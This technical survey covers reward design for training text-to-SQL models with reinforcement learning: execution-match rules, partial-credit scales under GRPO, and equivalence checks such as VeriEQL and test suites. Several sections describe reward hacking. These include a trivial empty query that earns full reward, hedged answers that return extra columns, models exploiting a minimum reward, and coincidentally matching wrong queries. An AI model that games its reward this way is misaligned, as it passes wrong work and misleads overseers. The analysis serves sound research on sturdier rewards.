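SQL promises no particular row order unless a query has `ORDER BY`, so a check can ignore order except when the reference query asks for one. When it does, Gao and colleagues compare the two results as lists, row by row. The check in *Archer* (2024), a text-to-SQL dataset, looks for `ORDER BY` only in the outermost part of the reference query, because sorting inside a subquery doesn't set the order of the final rows. Ties are again a problem when results are compared as lists. If the shop ranks its customers by number of orders, Ben comes first, but Ana and Chloe are tied and can follow in either sequence, and only one sequence matches the reference.

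Ignoring row order, as BIRD does, would affect few Spider questions. Only 24 of its test questions, about 1%, have a reference query with `ORDER BY` and no `LIMIT`.

Questions rarely specify the order of columns. Database courses teach students to put the grouping column first and the computed value second, but Renggli and colleagues found that Spider's annotators don't always do so, so the model can't reliably predict the order. A check could try every order of the columns, but the number of orders grows from 24 for four columns to more than 3.6 million for ten.

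Some checks avoid this search by comparing each column separately, which ignores which values belong in the same row. If Ben spent 45 and Chloe spent 90, a result that gives Ben 90 and Chloe 45 has the same values in each column. *SQL-ASTRA* (2026) uses a comparison like this to give partial credit during training, and caps the credit below full reward because of this flaw.

Extra columns can affect scores far more than column order does. Martín-Abellán and Kröll tested their system on 49 questions about electricity meters and scored it by three rules. The strict rule required the reference's columns in the same order, the partial rule allowed any order, and the relaxed rule also allowed extra columns. A single 397-billion-parameter model scored 36.7% under the strict rule, 37.1% under the partial rule and 54.7% under the relaxed rule.

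Many of the extra columns were useful, such as the key the query grouped by. The relaxed rule makes sense for judging whether a person could use the result, but as a reward it would encourage models to hedge. A model unsure how to count the customers of 2023 could return `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` side by side. The relaxed rule would accept the resulting single row, (4, 2), because one column holds the right number.

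Requiring exactly the reference's columns also has a drawback, because annotators are inconsistent about which columns they include. One Spider question asks for the name and location of the oldest painting, but its reference query also returns the year, so a model that returns only the name and location will fail.

Column names cause less trouble. BIRD's script never reads them, so a model can call a column `total` or `order_count` without affecting its reward.

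The script compares numbers exactly. Ben's share of the shop's 2023 sales is 45/135, or 0.333..., so a query that rounds it to 0.33 fails against an unrounded reference. Martín-Abellán and Kröll allow a difference of 0.01. This tolerance accepts 0.33 but would also accept 0.34, so a tolerance that suits sums of money can be too loose for shares.

Some checks also convert values between types, so that the text "45" matches the number 45. Renggli and colleagues warn that a conversion can produce a wrong value without raising an error. For example, SQLite converts the text "n/a" to 0, which then matches a genuine zero.

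Comparing results requires a rule for NULL, the marker SQL uses for a missing value. In SQL, the test `NULL = NULL` is not true, so a comparison written in SQL can reject two identical results. BIRD's script is in Python, which treats two missing values as equal. In either language, whoever writes the reward must still decide whether a missing value should match a zero. The shop had no orders in 2021, so `SUM(amount)` for that year returns NULL, while a query that supplies a default returns 0, and most people would accept either. Questions can also be vague about missing values. Renggli and colleagues give the example of "What ages do people have?", where one query lists NULL among the ages and another leaves it out.

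### Robust execution match

Chen and colleagues designed robust execution match, a comparison that counts repeated rows but accepts columns in any order. It first sorts the rows of both results by the columns with the most distinct values, unless the reference query contains `ORDER BY`. It then searches for the column order that gives the best match, and passes the query only if that match is perfect.

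The full algorithm takes some shortcuts. It first pairs columns that have the same name in both results. It then compares the contents of the remaining columns and picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total agreement. If the results share no column names and neither has more than four columns, it tries every column permutation and realigns the rows each time. For wider results, it aligns the rows on one or two columns. Finally, it multiplies the score by a penalty if the model's result has extra rows or columns.

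In the shop example, the query with swapped columns uses the same column names as the reference, so every cell matches and the score is 1. The query without `DISTINCT` returns five rows where the reference returns three, so the penalty multiplies its score by 3/5 and the check rejects it. The hedged answer with two counts also fails, because it returns two columns where the reference has one, and the extra column halves its score.

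Aligning rows can take time proportional to the cube of their number, which makes long results slow to check. In wide results, alignment on one or two columns can go wrong if those columns contain repeated values, and the check may then reject a correct query. The method also decides whether row order matters by looking for `ORDER BY` in the reference query, so it has the same problem with ties.

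Chen and colleagues call their robust measure stricter than standard execution match, but it is more forgiving about columns, so it can produce lower or higher scores depending on the benchmark. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored lower by the robust measure than by the standard one on BIRD (64.0% versus 68.0%) but higher on Spider (85.3% versus 81.9%).

To test whether the comparison matters as a reward, they trained 8-billion-parameter models with each version and scored them on BIRD's development set by both measures.

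| Reward during training | Standard measure | Robust measure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard match | 69.2% | 63.7% |
| Robust match | 69.6% | 66.7% |

The 0.4-point gain on the standard measure could be chance, since the second model's score varied by about 0.3 points between runs. The 3.0-point gain on the robust measure is more substantial, although a model should improve on the measure it trains on. Chen and colleagues also examined the errors and found that the model trained on the standard match did poorly on questions that need `DISTINCT` or `ORDER BY`. The standard match can't distinguish these cases, so the reward probably caused the weakness.

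That could happen because GRPO compares the rewards of rollouts for the same question. Suppose all eight rollouts return the right rows, but only three remove the duplicates. The set rule rewards all eight equally, so the model learns nothing about duplicates from that question. Under a multiset rule, only those three are accepted, and training favours them.

### Choosing the rule for each question

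Zhu and colleagues chose how to compare results for each question in BIRD-Platinum, their corrected sample of BIRD's training data. They kept BIRD's set comparison as the default and marked two kinds of question that need a different comparison.

Zhu and colleagues use a subset test for questions that ask for any two of something. Suppose the shop's question is "Give the numbers of any two orders from 2023". Orders 2, 3, 4 and 5 qualify, which makes six possible pairs. A reference query with `LIMIT 2` returns only one pair, so a model that picks a qualifying pair at random would fail five times out of six. Zhu and colleagues remove the limit from the reference query so that it returns all four orders, then check that the model's result is a subset of these and has the right size. The size test should count distinct rows, or a query that returned order 2 twice would pass.

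Renggli and colleagues noted in 2025 that no existing method could evaluate such questions properly, and suggested comparing the model's result with every valid answer. The subset test has the same effect without needing a list of them.

When a question asks for rows in a particular order, such as the five best-selling products from highest to lowest, Zhu and colleagues check that each value appears in the same row and column as in the reference result. This catches lists in the wrong order, but it also rejects results with swapped columns and can reject a correct list when products are tied.

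Marking by hand whether each question requires ordered results takes more work than looking for `ORDER BY` in the reference query, but it follows what the user asked for. If someone asks for the names of the five biggest customers, the annotator will probably use `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT 5` to find them. A check that relies on the keyword would then reject the right five names in a different order, even though the question doesn't ask for a ranking.

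These rules apply to the training data. Zhu and colleagues reported accuracy using the ordinary set comparison, as earlier work did, so their published scores don't measure whether results have the right order or number of repeats.

### Questions with empty results

The shop had no orders in 2021, so the correct query for "Which customers ordered in 2021?" returns no rows. So does this one:

`SELECT 1 WHERE False`

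This query reads no table and has nothing to do with the question, but it earns full reward under any of the comparisons above. Zhu and colleagues call this a classic case of reward hacking and advise against training on questions with empty answers.

A model can also earn the reward by accident. Renggli and colleagues describe a bakery database that stores the word "Cake" with a capital letter, while models typically filter for "cake". The query runs without an error but returns no rows. On most questions the model gets no reward for this mistake, but if the correct result is also empty, the two results match and the model is rewarded. Training then strongly reinforces the faulty query if the other rollouts fail.

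Rewarding an empty result could also do damage beyond the question itself, because it would probably teach the model to submit empty results without looking further. For a model that can run queries before it answers, an unexpectedly empty result is a useful sign that a filter or join is wrong. Chen and colleagues show their trained model using a similar sign. When its first query returned NULLs, it worked out that integer division could be the cause and corrected the query.

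Empty results are especially likely when the test database holds little data. *Taming SQL Complexity* points out that many different wrong queries can then return nothing and so appear correct.

Zhu and colleagues changed the filters in questions with empty answers, and confirmed with an automatic test that each corrected reference query returned at least one row. Martín-Abellán and Kröll also checked that none of their reference results was empty. But real users do ask questions whose answer is "none", and a model that is never trained on one may learn to loosen its filters until the query returns something.

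A test for empty results doesn't catch every trivial target. If the database has no orders from 2021, the reference query for "How many orders came in during 2021?" returns one row containing 0. The question passes the test, and `SELECT 0` earns full reward. An average over no orders returns one row containing NULL, which `SELECT NULL` matches. A filter for training questions should also check for results with only a single zero or NULL.

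## Turning a pass or fail into a number for training

Comparing two results gives a pass or fail, but GRPO needs a number for each rollout. The simplest choice is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Many systems add a middle level for SQL that runs but returns the wrong result. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives such a query 0.1, and *TRUST-SQL* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives it 0.2. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (Kulkarni and Srikumar, 2025) uses a much wider scale, with a penalty of 100 for a query that fails to run and a bonus of 1,000 for a perfect result. *Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) adds up six rewards, two of which measure how closely the query resembles the reference. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tests several scales on one model, including one that is almost purely pass or fail.

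| System | Correct result | Runs, wrong result | Fails to run | Added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papicchio and colleagues, sparse version | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 for format |
| Yao and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | None |
| Jian and colleagues | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 for following the protocol |
| Dai and colleagues, before weighting | 2 | 1 | 0 | Format, text match, tables and columns used, exploration |
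| Pourreza and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 0 | Up to 1 each for format, tables and columns used, and shared token pairs; up to 2 from a language-model judge if the result is wrong |
| Kulkarni and Srikumar | 1,101 | 1 to 101, depending on overlap with the answer | −100 | None |

### What GRPO does to the scale

GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. In the earlier example with two correct rollouts out of eight, replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with 1 and −1 moves the mean to −0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.87, but the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58.

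A middle reward level changes what the model learns because it changes the spacing between rewards, for example in a group where one rollout is correct, three run but return the wrong result, and four fail to run.

| Rollouts | Advantage with 1 or 0 | Advantage with 1, 0.2 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | +2.65 | +2.53 |
| 3 run, wrong result | −0.38 | 0 |
| 4 fail to run | −0.38 | −0.63 |

Training reinforces the correct rollout about equally with or without the middle reward level. With that level, training discourages only the queries that fail to run, and not the three that run but return the wrong result.

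The effect is larger when no rollout is correct. If three of eight queries run and five fail, the rewards are three 0.2s and five 0s. The mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation is about 0.097, so each runnable query gets (0.2 − 0.075) / 0.097, or about +1.29, and each broken one gets −0.77. Three fully correct queries among five wrong ones would get the same advantages. A pass-or-fail reward would give this group no signal, but the middle level trains the model strongly towards SQL that merely runs. A rollout that submits `SELECT 1` gets +1.29, while one with the right logic and a misspelt column name gets −0.77.

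A smaller middle level does not prevent this. With 0.1 or 0.001 in place of 0.2, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion and the advantages stay the same. The problem fades as the model stops writing broken SQL, because a group of eight wrong queries that all run has equal rewards again. Pourreza and colleagues found that 93% of queries from their 7-billion-parameter model were valid before any reinforcement learning. At that rate, if failures were independent, 56% of groups of eight would contain no broken query.

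Kulkarni and Srikumar sample only two rollouts per question and standardise their rewards. Whenever the two rewards differ, this gives +1 and −1, whether they started as 1,101 and −100 or 41 and 40, so only their ranking affects training. On questions about athletes' careers, training raised SQLCoder-7B's share of exactly right answers from 31.5% to 49.8% and cut its share of failing queries from 25.4% to 14.7%. CodeGemma-7B also produced fewer failing queries, but its answers got no more accurate.

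Small format terms can gain weight in the same way. Jian and colleagues add a 0.1 format reward only if every step follows the protocol and no query causes a database error. If all eight rollouts are correct but one hit an error and recovered, that rollout scores 1.0 while the others score 1.1, and its advantage is −2.65. The model then learns to avoid risky exploratory queries, even ones that led to a correct answer.

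### The case for partial credit

Pourreza and colleagues argue that a pass-or-fail reward is too sparse because it gives a nearly correct query the same score as a completely wrong one. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question "How many female students are enrolled?" A query whose only mistake is to filter on 'Female' when the database stores 'F' earns 0, the same as a query about invented tables. On hard questions, most groups of rollouts contain no correct answer, so a pass-or-fail reward wastes most of the computation spent on those questions.

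Partial credit can come from the result or from the text of the query. Papicchio and colleagues use the result, measuring what share of the returned cells are right (cell precision), what share of the reference's cells the query found (cell recall), and how closely the number of rows matches. If the shop asks which customers ordered in 2023 and a query returns the year beside each customer number, half of its cells are right and no reference cell is missing. The query earns partial credit, and a rollout without the extra column earns more. This works less well for questions with a single number as the answer. A wrong count shares no cell with the right one, and both results have one row, so all wrong counts earn the same score.

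Giving credit for text that resembles the reference query covers such cases, but it also rewards writing the query the way the annotator did. In *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model counts the edits needed to turn the query into the reference, and the reward is 1/(x + 1) for x edits. A query with the wrong year needs one edit and gets 0.5, while a correct query that needs nine edits gets 0.1.

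Pourreza and colleagues chose their weights so that no wrong query would outscore a correct one, but the weights alone don't seem to ensure this. A correct query gets 3 points for execution, and a wrong one can get up to 2 from the judge, so the correct query may lead by only 1 point if the judge gives it none. The two rewards for resembling the reference can together favor the wrong query by almost 2 points. A wrong query that closely resembles the reference could therefore beat a correct one written quite differently, unless the judge gives the wrong query a low score.

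Text similarity also misses some serious errors, because the right and wrong conditions for a join may differ by only a token or two. Nair and colleagues estimate the gap between a reward's average scores for queries with and without a given type of error. Going from execution alone to a mixture like that of Pourreza and colleagues widens the gap from 0.35 to 0.48 for errors in choosing tables and columns, but only from 0.31 to 0.34 for faulty joins. These are rough figures, calculated from the error counts of systems not trained by reinforcement learning.

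### The case against

Yao and colleagues tried several finer-grained rewards and found no significant improvement. They report that these rewards made their models "lazy", collecting easy points instead of working towards a correct query. They give no figures for these trials. Their own reward is often called pure pass or fail, including by Nair and colleagues, but it gives 0.1 for SQL that runs.

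A model can score well without a complicated reward. The largest model from Yao and colleagues, with 32 billion parameters, reached 71.8% on BIRD's test set, the best result for a single model at the time. Dave and colleagues describe a later Databricks model that reached 73.6% with simple verifiable rewards and no training data beyond BIRD's own. Neither result shows how partial credit would have affected the score.

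### Experiments that compare rewards

Several experiments compare a simpler reward with a richer one. *Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the most elaborate reward. Its model can revise its query during training and earns points for improving it. The table gives accuracy on BIRD's development set. Qwen is a family of open models from Alibaba, and the number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

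| Experiment | Starting model | Training questions | Simpler reward | Richer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pourreza and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8,026 from BIRD | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Yao and colleagues, against the richer reward of Pourreza and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | BIRD, filtered in different ways | 66.5% | 65.3% |
| Papicchio and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | About 9,000 from BIRD | 54.5% | 59.6% |
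| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20,000 from BIRD, Spider and a synthetic set | 61.2% | 64.3% |

Pourreza and colleagues added their rewards one at a time. Accuracy was 62.3% with execution alone and rose to 62.8% after adding a reward for valid syntax, 63.1% after one for using the reference's tables and columns, 63.8% after one for shared token pairs, and 64.0% after the judge. The development set has 1,534 questions, so the total gain is 26 questions, and each step adds between 4 and 10. Steps that small could easily be due to chance. The reward for shared token pairs had a much clearer effect on style, raising measured similarity to the reference by 3.9 points but accuracy by less than 0.7.

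To compare their system with *Reasoning-SQL*, Yao and colleagues retrained it from a 14-billion-parameter model on BIRD alone, and they report a lead of 66.5% to 64.2%. But in *Reasoning-SQL*, 64.2% is the score of an untrained model prompted with examples of the trained model's reasoning. The trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 65.3%, which cuts the lead to 1.2 points. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two systems used different prompts and filtered the training questions differently, and *Reasoning-SQL* used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to narrow down the tables and columns beforehand.

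Papicchio and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, changing only the reward. Their best reward, the gated reward, gives 0 to a query that fails to run. Otherwise, it scores the overlap between the query's results and the reference results, with a minimum of 0.1 if the output has the right format. They also retested the rewards from *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* and from SQL-R1, an earlier system that adds points for format, valid syntax and length.

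| Reward for Qwen3-4B | BIRD | Average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 61.9% |
| Pass or fail, plus format | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| Overlap of results, plus format | 55.8% | 68.5% |
| Gated overlap | 59.6% | 68.7% |
| *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* | 56.3% | 67.7% |
| SQL-R1 | 57.0% | 66.9% |

Every reward with some partial credit beat the nearly pure pass-or-fail reward. Even the 0.1 for runnable SQL in the *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* reward seems to have helped. Papicchio and colleagues scored each model three times but trained with a single random seed, so repeating the training could change the order of the closer results. The gated reward's 5-point lead on BIRD is less likely to be due to chance.

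The advantage didn't hold for larger models. At 14 billion parameters, the differences between rewards narrowed, and the gated reward fell behind the pass-or-fail one. Papicchio and colleagues suspect that a more capable model learns to exploit the floor. Their best models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were both trained with the pass-or-fail reward, and scored 58.8% and 61.3% on BIRD. The 8-billion model did slightly worse than the 4-billion one, so the evidence for a simple rule based on size is weak.

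### Rewarding improvement

Zhang and colleagues let the model make up to four attempts at each training question. After a wrong attempt, a program compares the query with the reference and reports errors in specific clauses, such as a missing join. A correct result earns 2 points on the first attempt, 1 on the second, 0.5 on the third and 0.25 on the fourth. Correct format adds 0.5, and so does SQL that runs on both the first and last attempts. The model also earns up to 1 point depending on how much closer its last query is to the reference than its first was, and loses 0.25 if the last query is no closer.

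When the points were not halved at each attempt, accuracy on BIRD fell from 64.3% to 47.5%, below the untrained model's 52.3%. The model had learned to rely on feedback that isn't available when it is tested. The reward formula helps explain why. Taken literally, it applies the 0.25 penalty even to a model that is right first time, since its first and last queries are the same, so that model scores 2.75. Without the halving, a model that runs a wrong query and then corrects it scores 3 plus the credit for improvement, which is always more. With the halving, it scores 2 plus that credit, which is more only if the first query was very unlike the reference.

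In the single-turn version, which scored 61.2%, the model gets no feedback and no reward for improvement. The 3.1-point difference therefore combines the effect of the reward with the effect of telling the model which clauses were wrong. The full system from Zhang and colleagues also has little or no lead over a much simpler one from Yao and colleagues, which starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model and takes a majority vote over eight answers. The simpler system scored 64.8% on BIRD and 87.1% on Spider's test set, compared with 64.3% and 87.8% for the full system, though the training data and prompts differed.

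### Why the conclusions differ

Partial credit helps most when many groups contain no correct rollout, which is more common when the starting model is weak. Papicchio and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model started at 49.0% on BIRD. Pourreza and colleagues' model started at 58.7%, with help choosing tables and columns, and gained less from partial rewards. Papicchio and colleagues also kept groups whose rollouts all passed or all failed, instead of replacing them with mixed ones, which puts a pass-or-fail reward at a further disadvantage.

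Yao and colleagues' simple reward worked partly because they started from strong models. Their 7-billion-parameter system scored 63.9% when trained from a general coding model and 67.6% when trained from OmniSQL, a model already fine-tuned on a large synthetic set of SQL questions. A better prompt raised their 32-billion-parameter system from 67.9% to 70.5%. Both changes affected scores more than most differences between rewards do, so we can learn little about which reward is best by comparing results across papers.

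Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning doesn't always help, though. Papicchio and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on 5,682 examples of another model's reasoning, and after reinforcement learning it often performed worse than the same model without fine-tuning. They suggest that copying one style of reasoning left it with fewer approaches to explore.

The effect of partial credit also depends on how a system scales advantages. If it divides by each group's standard deviation, three runnable queries in a group with no correct ones each get an advantage of +1.29, about half the +2.65 that a lone correct rollout gets among seven failures. If it subtracts the mean but skips the division, the two advantages are 0.125 and 0.875, a ratio of seven. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch of questions keeps that ratio. Papicchio and colleagues got their best results with group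 scaling and the gated reward for the small model, and with batch scaling and a pass-or-fail reward for the larger ones.

On this evidence, partial credit is worth trying when a model rarely succeeds, and basing it on the query's result is safer than basing it on the query's text. Partial credit matters less once the model succeeds often, and a minimum reward for any SQL that runs may then do harm.

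### One score for many steps

When a model can query the database before answering, a terminal reward gives even less information about which steps were right. Suppose the model doesn't know the shop's tables. In one rollout, it runs two pointless queries on `customers`, then finds `orders` and writes the correct query. In another, it goes straight to `orders` and checks how the years are stored, but omits `DISTINCT` from its final query. Since all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, training makes the pointless queries more likely and the check less likely.

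Over many rollouts these errors partly cancel, since good exploration leads to correct answers more often than bad exploration. But longer rollouts contain more steps that didn't affect the outcome, and the signal for any one step gets weaker.

Guo and colleagues consider a terminal reward "too sparse" for such rollouts, especially on hard questions, so they reward the model's checks of its drafts as well as the drafts' clause matches. When the model judges the result of running a draft, it gets 1 for rejecting a query that raised an error or approving one that returned a result. It gets 0 for rejecting a query that returned a result, even if the query was wrong. The model also checks each draft against the earlier conversation, and gets a higher reward for approving a draft that matches the reference's clauses or rejecting one that doesn't.

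Guo and colleagues add all these step rewards to the terminal reward, and every token in the rollout again gets the same advantage, so training doesn't single out the good steps. But the step rewards can separate rollouts that end equally badly, so a group with no correct answer can still provide a training signal. To deal with sparse rewards, Guo and colleagues also sample 20 rollouts for each question, drop the questions the model always gets right, and train on the rest from easiest to hardest.

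Jian and colleagues do separate the steps. Their model starts with no description of the database. It explores the database, proposes the tables and columns it needs, drafts and runs a query, and then submits an answer. The final answer gives one advantage for the whole rollout. A schema reward gives another, which applies only to tokens up to the model's last proposal. The schema reward is 1 if the proposed tables and columns are exactly those in the reference query and the final result is correct, and 0 otherwise.

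| How the model gets credit for exploring | BIRD accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Schema reward added to the terminal score | 58.7% |
| Separate advantage, weight 0.125 | 64.0% |
| Separate advantage, weight 0.25 | 64.5% |
| Separate advantage, weight 0.375 | 54.2% |

In *TRUST-SQL*, adding the schema reward to the terminal score did worse than leaving it out, while applying it only to the exploration raised accuracy by 3.6 points. *TRUST-SQL* reports a 9.9% improvement over standard GRPO in its abstract, but the baseline for that figure is the version with the mixed score. The improvement over GRPO with no schema reward is 5.9%.

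The separate credit for exploration is easy to get wrong. With the credit weighted at 0.375, the model kept exploring and its answers got worse. When Jian and colleagues gave the schema reward even when the final result was wrong, accuracy fell to 52.7% and the model again took more turns. Giving the reward only for correct results fixes this, but a group with no correct rollout still gets no credit for good exploration. The reward also includes a form of exact match, since a correct query that uses a different table from the reference gets no credit for its exploration.

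## Wrong queries that return the right result

Rewards divide their points in different ways, but they usually rely on execution match to determine which rollouts count as correct, and a wrong query can match by coincidence. Zhu and colleagues found a typical case during training, where the question was how much a customer spends on an average book order. The reference query adds up the item prices in each order and averages the totals, while the model's query averages the individual item prices. The two averages are equal because this customer never bought more than one item at a time.

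The same thing can happen in the shop if a table called `items` lists the price of each item and the order it belongs to. Suppose the question is how much Ben, customer 8, spends per order on average. In the reference query, `USING (order_id)` pairs each item with its order:

`SELECT AVG(total) FROM (SELECT SUM(price) AS total FROM items JOIN orders USING (order_id) WHERE customer_id = 8 GROUP BY order_id)`

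The model forgets to group the items by order:

`SELECT AVG(price) FROM items JOIN orders USING (order_id) WHERE customer_id = 8`

| | Item prices in database A | Item prices in database B |
|---|---|---|
| Order 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Order 3 | 20 | 12 and 8 |
| Order 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Reference query returns | 15 | 15 |
| Model's query returns | 15 | 11.25 |

If training uses database A, the wrong query gets full reward.

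This problem predates language models that write SQL. Many semantic parsers, which translate sentences into programs, were trained on questions paired only with answers. Searches for programs that gave the right answer also found incorrect programs that gave it, known as spurious programs. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, say these programs "evaluate to correct answers for the wrong reasons", and favour programs that treat the same phrase the same way across related inputs. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, compare what candidate programs do when they run and use a majority vote to drop those that differ most from the rest.

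*Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) uses a simpler defence. Its dataset pairs each true-or-false statement with four images, so a program that guesses has a 1 in 2 chance of being right on one image but only a 1 in 16 chance on all four. Text-to-SQL can test each query on many more databases, because running the reference query on a new database gives the expected result without more annotation.

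### Searching for a database where two queries differ

Since no program can decide equivalence for every pair of queries, He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, solve a smaller problem, which is whether two queries agree on every database with at most N rows in each table. Their checker takes the two queries, the schema, and the rules that the data must obey, such as every order having its own number. It then takes three steps:

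1. Create N rows for each table, with unknowns in place of the values. Any row can also be absent, so these rows cover every database up to that size.
2. Build a logical formula that is true only if the values obey the rules and the two queries return different results.
3. Pass the formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make it true.

For example, the conditions `amount > 20` and `amount >= 40` both select the orders worth 40 and 90 from the shop's table. For a table with one order of unknown amount, the solver must find a value above 20 but below 40, such as 21. A table with a single order worth 21 is a counterexample, meaning a database on which the two queries return different results. If no values make the results differ, the queries are equivalent up to the bound.

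A valid counterexample proves that two queries differ, but a proof of equivalence up to a size bound doesn't rule out differences on larger databases. Zhu and colleagues set the bound at two rows per table. That is enough to separate the queries for the average-order question, which differ on a single order with two items. It isn't enough to separate a query that keeps customers with fewer than four orders (`HAVING COUNT(*) < 4`) from one that keeps those with fewer than five (`HAVING COUNT(*) < 5`). These differ only if a customer has exactly four orders, so VeriEQL would report them as equivalent at a bound of two.

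A few rows seem to be enough to expose most errors. In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) extended VeriEQL and tested the queries of one text-to-SQL system with bounds of one to seven rows. They found many more counterexamples with two rows than with one, but raising the bound above three added few.

Zhu and colleagues give full reward if VeriEQL can't process a query or takes more than 30 seconds on a pair, so other errors go undetected. In tests by He and colleagues, VeriEQL settled 77% of 24,455 query pairs, while the best earlier tool of this kind settled under 2%. On BIRD, Klopfenstein and colleagues found that the original VeriEQL could process about 85% of the queries that execution match accepts, and that their version, which adds support for dates and text functions, could process about 95%.

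### How many accepted queries fail a stricter check

Zhu and colleagues ran VeriEQL on the queries that execution match rewarded during 300 pilot steps with Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model. VeriEQL found counterexamples to 32.8% of them on average. The share ranged from 28.8% to 38.4% over the run and did not decline as the model improved. If the counterexamples are valid, the precision of execution match, measured against equivalence, was at most about 67%. It could be lower because VeriEQL misses some errors. If VeriEQL couldn't process 15% of the rewarded queries, it found counterexamples to about 39% of the rest.

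Some of the refuted queries may differ from the reference only in repeated rows. BIRD compares results as sets, which ignores repeats, but VeriEQL as published counts them. It can therefore refute a query for a missing `DISTINCT` even if the query's match with the reference was not a coincidence of the data. Klopfenstein and colleagues changed VeriEQL to compare sets, as BIRD does, and tested ten systems. Accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points, so they refuted 14% to 19% of the accepted queries. The top system fell from 71.3% to 58.8%, which put it in third place.

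On Spider, Zhong and colleagues compared query results on the original database with results on many generated ones. Across 21 systems, wrong queries passed on the original database for an average of 6.5% of all questions and 11.0% of the hardest. In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) applied the same generated databases to eight systems and reported failures as a share of accepted queries. They call their figures upper bounds because tied rows and ambiguous references cause some of the failures.

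| Queries | Stricter check | Accepted queries that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 during training | VeriEQL, two rows per table | 28.8% to 38.4% |
| Ten systems on BIRD | Extended VeriEQL, five rows per table | 14% to 19% |
| Eight systems on Spider | Generated databases | 8.1% to 14.9% |

These figures come from different models, questions and checks, so they don't show that training makes coincidental matches more common. Ascoli and colleagues report a higher worst case for language-model systems, in which execution match wrongly accepts 23.0% of all queries.

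A faulty query is much less likely to return the right result when the database holds more data. Rai and colleagues built synthetic retail databases and wrote realistic faulty queries for them. With 50 customers in the database, 29.2% of the faulty queries returned the right result, compared with 0.8% with 500 customers. Real databases are often larger than that, but many questions use only a small part of the data, such as one city or one customer.

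A refuted query can still answer the question correctly. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 refuted queries from one system and found that model errors explained only 26% of them. Ambiguous questions explained another 10%, and errors in the reference queries explained most of the rest. Zhu and colleagues had already corrected the reference queries in their training data, so model errors probably explain a larger share of their cases.

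### Whether the counterexamples could be real

If the shop sells only one item per order, averaging item prices always gives the right answer. But if the schema doesn't record this policy, VeriEQL will still refute the query with an imaginary order of two items. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a basketball database with a column that records whether team A won. Checking that column should give the same result as checking whether team A scored more points, but a generated database can contain a team that won with the lower score.

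Other counterexamples are mistaken. He and colleagues let a solver treat dates as integers and date functions as unknown functions. In principle, the solver could then invent a date in March 2023 whose year is 1990, and use it to refute a correct query that filters by year instead of by a range of dates. Klopfenstein and colleagues modelled dates more exactly and then ran both queries on each counterexample to confirm that the results differed, but 4% to 7% of the counterexamples failed this test. Zhu and colleagues don't mention testing theirs.

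*SpotIt+* (Tremante, He and colleagues, 2026) extracts likely rules from example databases so that its counterexamples look more like real data. This could backfire when a wrong query returns the right result only because of a quirk in the example data. If every order in the example has one item, the program might extract that as a rule and exclude orders with several items, so the wrong query would pass again.

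A person may therefore need to review the rules. *SeQLean* (2026) takes a list of possible rules, finds which ones the equivalence of two queries depends on, and gives a counterexample for each. In one case, one query adds up stored line totals and the other calculates them. The two agree only if the stored totals are up to date, and *SeQLean* gives a database with one outdated total on which they differ. Reviewing the rules for every rollout would be far too slow, but a team could do it once for each training database.

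### Testing on several databases

A test suite is a set of databases, and a query must return the same result as the reference query on all of them. Zhong and colleagues build one for each question by making small changes to the reference query. They change a number or text value, swap a column or comparison, or drop part of the query. If the shop's reference contains `year = 2023`, one variant has `year >= 2023`. The shop has no orders after 2023, so both queries return the same result on its own table.

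Zhong and colleagues then generate 1,000 random databases for each schema, including values from the reference query and values close to them. Some of the shop's random databases would therefore have orders from 2024. They keep a database only if the reference and a variant return different results on it but the same results on every database already kept. This leaves an average of 42 databases per question.

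On Spider's original databases, 5% of the variants returned the same result as their references. On the random databases, fewer than 1% did, and most of those were equivalent to their references. Zhong and colleagues also read 100 model queries that the suites accepted and clause matching rejected, and all 100 were equivalent to the reference. With a sample of that size, the true error rate among such queries could still be as high as 3%.

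Running all the reference queries for Spider's development set took 75 minutes on the suites, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases. For training, Zhong and colleagues suggest using a single random database for each question instead of the full suite. On their 21 systems, this gave the same verdicts as the full suites.

Test suites may be less reliable as a reward than for evaluation. Their databases exercise every part of the reference query, but not necessarily every part of the model's query, so a query that goes wrong only in an unusual case can pass. Zhong and colleagues hadn't seen models produce such queries, but warned that models might start to once researchers began optimising for the suites. Their suites cover Spider and ten other datasets, but not BIRD. ParSEval, a tool by Chen, Miao and colleagues, generates test databases for other schemas and lets the user choose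 which rules the data must follow.

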